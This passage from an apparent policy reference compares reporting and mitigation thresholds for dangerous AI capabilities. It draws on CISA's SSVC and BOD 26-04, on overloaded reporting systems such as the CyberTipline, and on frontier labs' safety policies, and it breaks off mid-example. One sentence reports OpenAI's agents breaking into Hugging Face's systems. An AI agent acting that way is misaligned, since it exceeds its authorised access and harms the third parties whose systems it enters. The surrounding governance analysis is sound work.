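Analysts mostly agreed on what attackers were doing and what the flaw let them do. They agreed much less on how much harm would follow, and this disagreement affected their final decisions. Kappa somewhat overstates the disagreement because it gives a one-step difference the same weight as a four-step one. On the five-level safety impact scale, no two analysts ever differed by more than two steps.

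Other features of the trial favored SSVC. Five of the six analysts were its authors, and they shared an employer and many unstated assumptions. They made about ten changes afterwards, such as clarifying definitions and replacing a question about the software's value to its supplier, but did not test agreement again. CVSS ratings are also inconsistent. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional users whose ratings differed from one another's and from their own earlier ones.

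A more recent test had better results. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight independent raters assessed threats to the protocol. They practised on two examples, then rated each threat on 21 factors without choosing a severity band themselves. The bands calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). That figure is not corrected for chance, and if most of the threats fell into one band, high agreement would be likely even by chance. The result is still some evidence that it helps to have raters practise beforehand and to ask them about separate factors instead of the overall verdict.

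A method can be wrong even when the analysts using it agree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how CISA's SSVC decision tree, CVSS and two systems that estimate the likelihood of exploitation rated 600 Microsoft flaws, and found very low agreement between the four. Only five flaws were in every system's top 100, according to Hellsten and colleagues' summary of the study. Four random lists of 100 would share fewer than one flaw on average, so the systems have a little in common. SSVC was also one of three systems that put too many flaws in their high-priority categories.

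### What CISA changed in 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix flaws. The directive has four questions, as CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

- Can people on public networks reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps of exploiting it?
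- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadlines below follow the decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
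| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is to find out whether someone has already broken in. Once the Struts flaw was in the catalogue, a federal agency with the flaw in a public website would have three days to fix it and would also have to do this check.

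The four questions no longer cover mission prevalence or public well-being, the topics most similar to those on which the SSVC analysts had agreed least. CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every flaw that has a CVE number, the standard public identifier, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. These changes should make the deadlines far more consistent, but without the mission and well-being questions, a federal website that pays benefits can have the same deadline as one that shows a cafeteria menu.

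The directive is stricter than the 2022 tree in that a flaw nobody has yet exploited can get a three-day deadline if it is exposed and automatable and gives total control. CISA (2026) warned that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. The rules are also spreading beyond the agencies' own systems. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

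### Where a capability differs from a software flaw

A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a product, so anyone with one of those versions can run the same attack and will usually get the same result. A model's capability is a matter of degree, and how much of it a test reveals depends on elicitation, so two testers can report different results for the same model without either making a mistake. A failed attack on a patched program is fairly convincing evidence that the patch works, but a failed test of a model may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

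The outcomes in CISA's tree differ mostly in how quickly the flaw should be fixed. A capability often has no equivalent fix. Training the skill out of the model would take it away from defenders too. Safeguards leave the skill in place and can fail, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Usually the most anyone can do is limit who uses the model while defenders strengthen the likely targets.

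AI capabilities also apply to many systems. A coordinator can find out which agencies run Apache Struts, but a model that is good at breaking into networks threatens hospitals, banks and water utilities at once, so the coordinator can't usefully narrow down who is affected.

CISA's analysts also have a long record to draw on. Their decision tree has no value for "unknown", so when they lack an answer they choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 984 entries by August 2023, about 0.5% of all known flaws, according to Hellsten and colleagues. No comparable record shows whether AI capabilities led to harm, so assumptions about them are much closer to guesses.

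For these reasons, the 2022 tree would need changes before it could be used for AI capabilities. Its top outcome, Act, requires active exploitation, so a newly discovered capability could not reach it until someone had misused that capability. Capability reporting is meant to give warning before that happens.

Speed is also a weaker reason to use a decision tree for AI than for software flaws. Koscinski and colleagues note that the US vulnerability database added 29,004 flaws in 2024, whereas the coordinated disclosure proposal includes an estimate of at most 1,000 AI reports a year. An office could have experts read every AI report. For AI, the tree would mainly help parties with different interests say exactly where they disagree.

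### An illustrative tree for AI findings

The tree below is this reference's own illustration. No government or developer uses it, and its numbers are starting points for an argument.

| Decision point | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | **Preliminary:** a single test or small trial. **Confirmed:** a second team or a larger controlled study got the same result. |
| Scale of plausible harm | **Low:** fewer than 10 deaths in one plausible attack. **Medium:** 10 to 1,000. **High:** more than 1,000. |
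| Uplift over existing tools | **Minor:** users succeed less than twice as often as with existing tools. **Major:** at least twice as often. |
| Who can reach the model | **Contained:** only the developer's staff and approved testers. **Open:** customers, the public or a thief. |
| Time until others have the capability | **Long:** more than six months. **Short:** six months or less. |

For damage to property, $10 million counts as one death. Like CISA's analysts, the user merges some of the answers:

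- Harm and uplift combine into the *stakes*. They are high if harm is high and uplift major. They are medium if harm is high and uplift minor, or harm is medium and uplift major. Otherwise they are low.
- Access and time combine into the *pressure*. A finding is pressing if the model is open or others will have the capability within six months.

| | Preliminary, not pressing | Preliminary, pressing | Confirmed, not pressing | Confirmed, pressing |
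|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Record | Record | Record | Record |
| Medium stakes | Record | Notify | Notify | Report in full |
| High stakes | Notify | Report in full | Report in full | Act now |

"Record" means the finder keeps the result and classifies it again if anything changes. "Notify" means sending the coordinator a one-page notice within seven days, and "report in full" means sending a complete report within 72 hours. "Act now" means calling the coordinator the same day and then sending the full report, while the developer restricts the model or adds safeguards. The reporting threshold is the line between "record" and "notify", and the mitigation threshold is the line between "report in full" and "act now".

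In a hypothetical case, a chatbot already on sale gives expert-level instructions for a chemical attack that could kill several dozen people. The developer compares people using the chatbot with people using a search engine, and the two groups do equally well. Harm is medium but uplift is minor, so the stakes are low and the developer records the finding. Four months later, the developer connects the chatbot to new software tools. In a small trial, people using the chatbot with these tools produce a workable plan three times as often as the search-engine group. Uplift is now major, which raises the stakes to medium. The evidence is preliminary and the public can use the chatbot, so the outcome is "notify".

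Suppose an unreleased model takes over a simulated regional power grid in a single test. The evaluators think a winter blackout could kill more than 1,000 people, and no existing tool comes close to matching the model. Only staff can use it, but the evaluators expect a rival to catch up in four months. Because the stakes are high and the finding is urgent, the developer must report in full even though the evidence is preliminary. A government tester then gets the same result, and the outcome becomes "act now". The developer postpones the release and tightens security around the weights, while the responsible agency warns grid operators.

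If the developer's staff had expected the rival to need a year, the confirmed finding would have stayed at "report in full". Whether the developer has to delay its product therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can check at the time. The coordinator is probably better placed to make that forecast, since it sees reports from several developers and loses no revenue from a delay. The coordinator should also arrange the second test itself, because otherwise a developer could avoid "act now" by never repeating an alarming result.

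Another problem with the time estimate is that if rivals are close behind, warning defenders is more urgent but restricting this particular model achieves less. The parties might therefore want separate decision trees for reporting and restriction, much as SSVC has for suppliers and coordinators.

They also need a rule for missing answers. The cautious rule is to assume the more serious value until someone has measured it. Under that rule, the chatbot's developer would have had to notify the coordinator before running its first comparison, and the notice would have turned out to be a false alarm. Assuming the less serious value would avoid the false alarm, but it would reward developers for not measuring uplift.

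### Agreeing on the tree

If a developer, an outside evaluator, the coordinator and a grid operator have to agree on such a decision tree, they should settle the decision points before anyone proposes outcomes. Otherwise, a developer that knows a finding of "major uplift" will delay its products has a reason to define "major" narrowly.

Then the parties attach orders of magnitude to the words. SSVC avoids numbers, but here they only mark where one word stops applying and the next starts, and nobody adds or multiplies them. The parties also have to say what they are counting. "More than 1,000 deaths" could refer to one attack or to all attacks in a year, and to the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one.

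Next, each party classifies the same past findings on its own. Thirty findings might be enough to start, and most should be close calls, because easy cases make agreement look higher than it is. Everyone should work from the same information sheet, as in the SSVC trial. CERT/CC insisted on this because analysts in its informal tests often turned out to disagree about what the scenario was. The parties should write down the evidence for each answer and practise on a few examples first, as the raters in *Beyond the Mandate* did.

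They can then compare their answers one decision point at a time. In a hypothetical result, all four parties agree on who can reach the model in 28 of the 30 findings, on the strength of evidence in 24, on uplift in 19 and on harm in only 11, so they should focus on harm. They discuss it and find that the developer was counting deaths in a single attack, while the coordinator was counting deaths over a year. They add a sentence to the definition to fix this, then check whether it worked on a new batch of findings. Some disagreements will be about facts, such as how quickly a grid operator could restore power, and resolving those will take an expert or another test.

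Finally, the parties set a date to revise the tree. Nine software flaws prompted about ten changes to SSVC, so the first version of an AI tree will have mistakes. Six months might be a reasonable interval while models are improving quickly. CERT/CC gives each decision point a version number, which would let a coordinator see later which definition a finder had used.

All this can resolve disputes about meaning, but not disputes about how much risk to accept. If the parties give the same answers but want different outcomes, their dispute is about risk, and more work on the definitions won't help. For example, all four might agree that a finding has medium stakes and is confirmed and pressing, but the developer thinks a short notice is enough and the coordinator wants a full report.

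To handle such differences in SSVC, CERT/CC recommends keeping the definitions fixed and letting each team choose its own outcome for each combination, according to how much risk it will accept. One hospital can patch a flaw in three days and another in fourteen. But a developer and a coordinator cannot each have their own reporting threshold, because a report is either sent or not. If they can't compromise, somebody with authority over both, such as Congress or a regulator, has to decide.

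Low thresholds add expenses for developers and the coordinator, while thresholds that are too high leave the public to bear most of the harm. The parties can at least use the thirty findings already classified to check how many more reports a change would require. If moving one cell of the table from "notify" to "report in full" would have added four full reports, they can debate whether those reports are worth the expense and whether government should pay for the extra testing.

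## How low thresholds overload the offices that receive reports

Lowering a reporting threshold can cause an office to catch fewer serious findings if the extra reports take up time its staff need for the serious ones. The US systems for reporting child abuse images and suspicious bank transactions have had this problem for years, and critics expect it to recur under CISA's 2024 proposal for a federal rule on reporting cyberattacks.

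### The CyberTipline

US law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run since 1998 by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by government. NCMEC tries to locate the offender and the child, then passes the report to police. In the terms used for AI findings, the platforms are finders, NCMEC is the coordinator and the police are defenders.

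The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, 2024) and 21.3 million in 2025 (NCMEC, *2025 CyberTipline Report*). The share of reports that proved useful depends heavily on the definition of "useful".

| Measure | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| NCMEC considered the report actionable (all reports, 2022) | 49% |
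| NCMEC considered the report actionable (those sent to regional police task forces, 2023) | 74% |
| The report led to an arrest (task forces, two estimates) | 5% and 7.6% |
| Police rescued a child or reached out to one (one officer's estimate for his state, 2022) | 3.8% |
| NCMEC escalated the report as urgent (all reports, 2025) | 0.25% |

Some reports are not useful because the platform left out basic facts, such as the user's location. Others describe a viral image, which people often share in outrage or as a tasteless joke. Sharing it is illegal whatever the motive, so a platform that finds it must report it, even when its staff are sure that police will never investigate. A stricter threshold could remove the reports of viral images, but it wouldn't make platforms include the missing facts in the other reports.

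Missing facts in reports can be a large problem by themselves. In 2025 Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse material in data for training AI models, about 5% of the year's total. NCMEC told Senator Chuck Grassley that police could act on none of them (The Washington Times, 2026).

Officers interviewed by Grossman and colleagues struggled more with telling reports apart than with their volume. Two reports may each describe a user who uploaded one image, but only one leads to a person who is abusing a child. One single-image report led to five arrests, including the arrest of someone who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer said that many of his big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. A threshold that excluded the least alarming reports would have removed these too.

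A report's usefulness also depends on who receives it. One local officer called 90% of his reports "garbage", while an officer in a well-resourced department thought very few were truly unactionable. A rise in reports also doesn't necessarily mean more useless ones. After the REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report child sex trafficking, such reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which gives these figures, treats the new number as a more realistic picture of the crime.

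### Why reporters send everything

Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit image of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. If a platform doesn't report such an image and the person turns out to be 17, it may have broken the law, which in 2024 could mean a $300,000 fine and a public scandal. Mistakenly reporting an image of an adult wastes a police officer's time but does the platform almost no harm. An employee of a platform new to the system told the researchers that it was best to over-report, then asked them whether that was right.

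NCMEC could have answered that question, but it avoids putting such advice in writing. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes a 2016 federal appeals court ruling that NCMEC acts as part of government. If NCMEC told platforms what to look for, courts might treat the platforms' searches as warrantless government searches and throw out the evidence.

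Defensive over-reporting of this kind has a longer history in banking. Banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect a transaction is money laundering, and US financial firms file millions of these reports a year. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of this over-reporting. In the model, banks monitor transactions, government agencies use the banks' reports to choose whom to investigate, and a bank that fails to report laundering pays a fine.

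More reports can give investigators less information. When the fine for failing to report is moderate, a bank reports the transactions it finds most suspicious. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting less suspicious ones too. If it eventually reports every transaction, investigators know no more than if it had reported none, because a report no longer distinguishes one transaction from another. The bank still has a good idea of which customers look worst, but the investigators never learn this.

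A smaller fine could therefore improve the reports, and so could a charge for each one. Reporters could also say how worried they are. Platforms often refuse, because a wrong guess might create legal trouble or damage a prosecution. But Grossman and colleagues saw reports from one platform that gives its own assessment of important cases and repeatedly tells police to verify it. Police found these reports exceptionally helpful. A developer could likewise include its estimate of the chance that a finding is grave, provided the law does not punish honest estimates that turn out wrong.

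Takáts's 2006 working paper reports that the evidence fits the model, and a 2022 study by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues treats useless reporting as a central flaw that any anti-money-laundering system has to address. However, in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared reporting by Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks to account for general trends. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities intervened afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

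Pressure on reporters therefore doesn't always make their reports less useful. This may be because an inspector can get a bank to monitor its customers better, while a heavier fine for omissions mostly changes the bank's threshold for reporting.

### What makes a cyber incident "substantial"

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty starts only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. The version CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

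Companies would have to report only "substantial" incidents. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, list the four criteria:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that information leaks, someone alters it or its owner cannot get at it;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
- a significant operational disruption;
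- a significant compromise of a third party, such as a supplier.

Any one of these is enough, even if the affected system is not itself critical. According to JD Supra, the proposal excludes good-faith test attacks requested by a system's owner. Apart from that exclusion, it defines "substantial" largely with equally vague words.

Suppose criminals lock a power company's payroll system for a day. The electricity supply is unaffected, but the company's lawyers have 72 hours to decide whether this was a significant disruption, and the safe choice is to say it was. If only one in ten covered organisations reported an incident each year, CISA would receive about 31,600 reports, or 87 a day.

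Commenters told CISA that the definition would flood it with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), and participants in public meetings in June 2026 made the same complaint. CyberScoop reported that even the law's sponsor, Representative Yvette Clarke, said at a House hearing that CISA had gone too far. CISA repeatedly asked critics for specific language and objective criteria, which was fair because it is much easier to agree that a definition is too broad than to name the incidents it should leave out.

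Some participants also worried that the reports would put details of many companies' systems and unfixed weaknesses in one place, where an attacker might steal them. A coordinator for AI findings would face the same risk, and needless reports can add to it as well as take time to read.

CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing a September target, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The rule's final definition of a substantial incident is not yet public.

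### When a finding is worth reporting

A reporting threshold has to weigh false alarms against misses. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is grave, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss. Reporting the finding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, because it may turn out to be harmless. Not reporting it has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>FN</sub>, because it may turn out to be grave. Reporting is the better choice when *pC*<sub>FN</sub> is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, which is the same as

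*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If missing a grave capability is as bad as raising a false alarm, a finder should report anything that is more likely than not to be grave. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the threshold drops from 50% to 2%.

The cost of missing a grave AI finding is the harm that a report would have prevented, which is usually much smaller than the harm the capability could do. Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, there is a 1% chance that anyone will attempt it, and a warning would give defenders a 10% chance of stopping it. A miss then costs $10 million on average. Suppose also that a false alarm takes the coordinator 40 hours to review at $200 an hour, or $8,000. With these figures, the finder should report anything with more than a 0.08% chance of being grave.

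The same formula explains why the mitigation threshold is usually higher. If needlessly restricting the model would cost $5 million, and restricting it in time would also prevent $10 million of expected harm, the developer should act only when the probability exceeds 33%.

Those who over-report to protect themselves follow this rule too, but they count only their own costs and leave out the police officer's time. If an automated report costs a platform $1 and missing something illegal costs it $300,000, the platform does best to report anything with more than about a one-in-300,000 chance of being illegal.

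### What it costs to catch one more

In a hypothetical year, finders produce 400 findings, 8 of them grave. The coordinator can choose a loose threshold or a strict one. The fractions in the table are averages over many such years.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 5% |
| Grave findings reported | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| False alarms | 156.8 | 19.6 |
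| Total reports | 164.4 | 24.4 |
| Review time at 40 hours each | 6,576 hours | 976 hours |

The loose threshold adds 140 reports and catches 2.8 more grave findings. Each extra grave finding takes about 2,000 hours of review, roughly one person's working year. At the rate used above, that costs about $400,000, which is worth paying if missing one costs $10 million.

But the coordinator needs to have those people. An office with one full-time reviewer can read about 50 reports a year. Under the strict threshold, the reviewer reads all 24 reports and catches an average of 4.8 grave findings. Under the loose threshold, the reviewer can read only 50 of the 164 reports and, if nothing in them shows which to read first, catches an average of 2.3. The office would need two full-time reviewers, reading about 104 reports, to catch as many grave findings as it did under the strict threshold.

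When an office is full, a false alarm takes up 40 hours and also displaces another report that might have been serious. This added harm raises the sensible threshold under the formula. Staff often make this adjustment themselves without announcing it. Grossman and colleagues heard that police use experience and instinct to choose which CyberTipline reports to investigate, so the legal threshold stays the same while the practical one depends on how much time officers have. Delays add to the harm because platforms in 2024 had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time police asked for more.

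Staff numbers can also change faster than an agency can revise a rule. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. It has since added more than 200 and expects to add over 400 more. A coordinator that set its threshold when fully staffed and then lost staff this quickly would need to revise it within months.

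### A short notice before a full report

Much of the 6,576 hours goes to studying harmless findings in depth. The coordinator could instead ask for a short notice of everything above the loose threshold, similar to the one-page notice in the decision tree for AI findings. Screening these notices at two hours each would take its staff about 329 hours, and they would request full reports only on the findings that still look serious.

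Suppose this second screen passes 90% of grave findings and 10% of harmless ones. If the two screens' errors are independent, 6.8 grave findings and 15.7 harmless ones go to full review, which takes about 901 hours.

| | Hours a year | Grave findings caught, out of 8 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 976 | 4.8 | 60% |
| Notice, then full review | 1,230 | 6.8 | 85.5% |
| Loose threshold | 6,576 | 7.6 | 95% |

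The two-step system, which one reviewer can run, catches two more grave findings than the strict threshold, at about 125 hours each. Reviewing everything would catch another 0.76 grave findings, at about 7,000 hours for each additional one.

The two screens probably won't err independently. A model that recites frightening but freely available chemistry may alarm the developer and then the coordinator for the same reason. If the second screen's rates are right for findings in general, this mostly affects the workload. In the worst case, the first screen has already wrongly flagged all 39 harmless findings that the second would wrongly flag, and the total rises to about 2,200 hours. Sensitivity stays between 85% and 90%, because the second screen can't lose a grave finding that the first has already missed.

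Shared errors do more harm when the second check is meant to catch what the first one misses. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator screen the same findings and either can report them. If the developer misses 5% of grave findings and the evaluator independently misses 10%, 0.5% go unreported. But if both rely on a test with too small a token budget, the evaluator may miss everything the developer missed, and 5% would go unreported.

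A more serious worry is that the two-step system's 90% may be wrong. Reviewers who do well with full reports might recognise only 60% of grave findings from a one-page notice, in which case sensitivity would fall to 57%, below that of the strict threshold. Checking a random sample of rejected notices would rarely reveal this. About 142 notices would be rejected each year, on average fewer than one of them grave, so a yearly sample of ten would include a grave one about once in 19 years. The coordinator would learn more by rewriting known grave findings as notices and mixing them in with the real ones without telling reviewers.

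The coordinator should also decide for itself which notices are urgent. If finders can choose the tier, those who over-report to protect themselves will mark their notices urgent. Police complained to Grossman and colleagues that some platforms marked reports of sexual blackmail as high priority when the offender was in another country, where the officers could do little. The officers suspected the platforms of trying to shift the blame if something happened to the victim.

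### Weak signals that matter together

Developers apply a reporting threshold to each finding separately, but some findings matter only in combination. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new way of connecting models to laboratory software lets novices plan dangerous experiments. Three developers each get an odd test result that would be five times as likely if this were true. One such result raises the chance to about 9%, but all three together raise it to about 72%. If developers report only what they think is at least 20% likely, none of them reports, and nobody sees the three results together. This calculation assumes that the results are independent; if all three developers ran the same faulty test, the second and third results would add almost nothing.

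In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, argues for gathering weak signals. She wants AI companies and senior security officials to meet every week to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and send their assessment to one White House official with the authority to act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. A weekly meeting might have been too slow here, but an office already receiving notices from both companies could have connected the notices sooner.

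Easterly's main historical example is the summer before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government already had a memo about suspicious students at flight schools and knew that two Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country. It needed somebody to connect this information, and a lower reporting threshold would have added to what she describes as a flood. The right warnings are also easy to pick out afterwards, because nobody keeps a list of the memos from that summer that came to nothing.

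Connecting reports gets harder as they accumulate. The strict threshold's 24 reports can form 276 pairs, while the loose one's 164 can form more than 13,000, too many to compare by hand. Computers can do some of the comparing if the reports use the same terms. NCMEC automatically matches new files against ones its staff have already labelled, which frees analysts to look at new images. According to MeriTalk, CISA's updated form for cyber incidents, released in November 2026, collects information about attackers' methods in the standard terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, so that staff can spot connections between incidents.

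Developers can therefore report weak signs of a dangerous AI capability in a short, standard form, and the coordinator can keep these notices without forwarding each one. A grid operator that received every notice would soon be as overloaded as the police. It needs to know when several notices point to the same danger, or when a single notice is serious.

### Where AI findings differ

The older systems handle far more reports than an AI coordinator is likely to see soon. The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure estimated 100 to 1,000 a year. Fully reviewing 21.3 million reports is not possible, but in the invented example, doing so for all 400 findings, with no threshold, would take 16,000 hours, or eight people at a cost of about $3.2 million.

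Even a small group of reporters can send many reports. Just over 300 companies sent reports to the CyberTipline in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. A developer that ran automated tests on every intermediate version of a model could easily produce thousands of findings a year. The coordinator could ask developers to combine repeated results about one capability in a single report.

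Because there are so few developers, the coordinator can also call each one and explain what is wrong with a report. One platform told Grossman and colleagues that its AI tool had been sending many innocent files to the CyberTipline. NCMEC had emailed about the problem, but so kindly that the staff didn't realize how serious it was until they heard that NCMEC would name the company publicly. The coordinator could be blunter, and it would have less reason than NCMEC to fear that its advice might ruin a criminal case.

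Developers also have different interests from platforms and banks, which mostly report what their customers have done. A developer reports on its own product, and the finding may delay a release or embarrass the company, so without a penalty it will tend to report too little. A fine that would make a bank report everything might only make a developer report as much as it should. The companies that CIRCIA covers are more like developers, since they would be reporting attacks on themselves that they might prefer to keep quiet.

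Finally, missing a single AI finding could contribute to thousands of deaths. If a miss costs $10 billion on average, the formula puts the reporting threshold at less than one in a million, and no tester can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance. For dangers that large, the formula offers little guidance beyond reporting the finding, and the number of misses depends mainly on how good the tests are and whether anyone has time to read the results. In the example, going from one reviewer to four would raise the number of grave findings caught under the loose threshold from 2.3 to 7.6 out of 8. Lowering the threshold further could then add at most 0.4.

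## Developers' own thresholds for adding safeguards

Developers have written most of the rules on when to restrict an advanced AI model or add safeguards. They usually make what Anthropic calls an if-then commitment, in which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists other shared features, such as commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. But each company words its thresholds differently, and policies that sound alike can require different actions for the same model.

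### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

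| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

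If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence. It can decide that the model is above or below the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment or a test by outsiders. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall" (recall is also called sensitivity). However, the group may stop investigating if the automated scores are low, so a test that fails to detect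 a capability can end the inquiry before anyone tries a better one.

The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The framework doesn't require OpenAI to tell government about a finding, though OpenAI plans to consult US officials about nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major releases, with redactions where necessary, so an agency might learn of a finding on launch day, at the same time as the public. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

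### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, both to create or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage and to deploy them. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, probably crossed this threshold.

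The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. To meet it, a model must be able to replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred in the world.

At CB-1, Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. At CB-2, it applies protections at least that strong to a wider set of uses. It also identifies the most worrying routes to a weapon and gives policymakers recommendations about them.

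The policy then sets out more demanding standards for the whole industry at each level. At CB-2, for example, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to reliably get past a model's safeguards or to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these standards if other developers do not, because it thinks the least careful developers would then determine how fast the field advances.

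Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether development and release can go ahead. They base the decision on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The board and an outside trust that chooses some of the directors must also approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

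This policy also does not require the company to report findings to government. The Risk Reports must cover every model available to the public, but they must cover an internal model only if it raises concerns about sabotage by the AI or about automated research. A finding about an internal model's biological capabilities could therefore be left out of the reports until the model is released.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning margin

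The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company sets an alert threshold below each level, which a model should reach first.

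How far the alert threshold should be below the critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. Suppose a test score of 60% corresponds to the critical level, models gain up to 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and safeguards take a month to prepare. A model just below the alert threshold at one test could gain 15 points before the next, and another 5 while staff prepare the safeguards. The alert threshold can therefore be no higher than 40%. Testing every six weeks would allow a threshold of 47.5%, with fewer false alarms but twice as many tests. If weak elicitation can hide 5 points of capability, both thresholds drop by 5 points.

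Anthropic's policy once specified a sixfold buffer of this kind. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a reason to doubt any particular number, including the zero implied by having no buffer.

At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The company also aims to share information with government if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Once the company considers its safeguards adequate, it no longer has this reason to report, so its reporting threshold is higher than its mitigation threshold, the reverse of the usual order. Defenders might still want to know about the model's capabilities, since another developer could soon release a similar model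 with weaker safeguards.

### The same biological finding under three policies

In a hypothetical study, biology graduates try to work out how to produce a known toxin. 10% succeed with the tools of 2021, 20% with today's internet and older AI models, and 30% with the new model. The new model does not help them spread the toxin, and experts think an attack might kill several hundred people.

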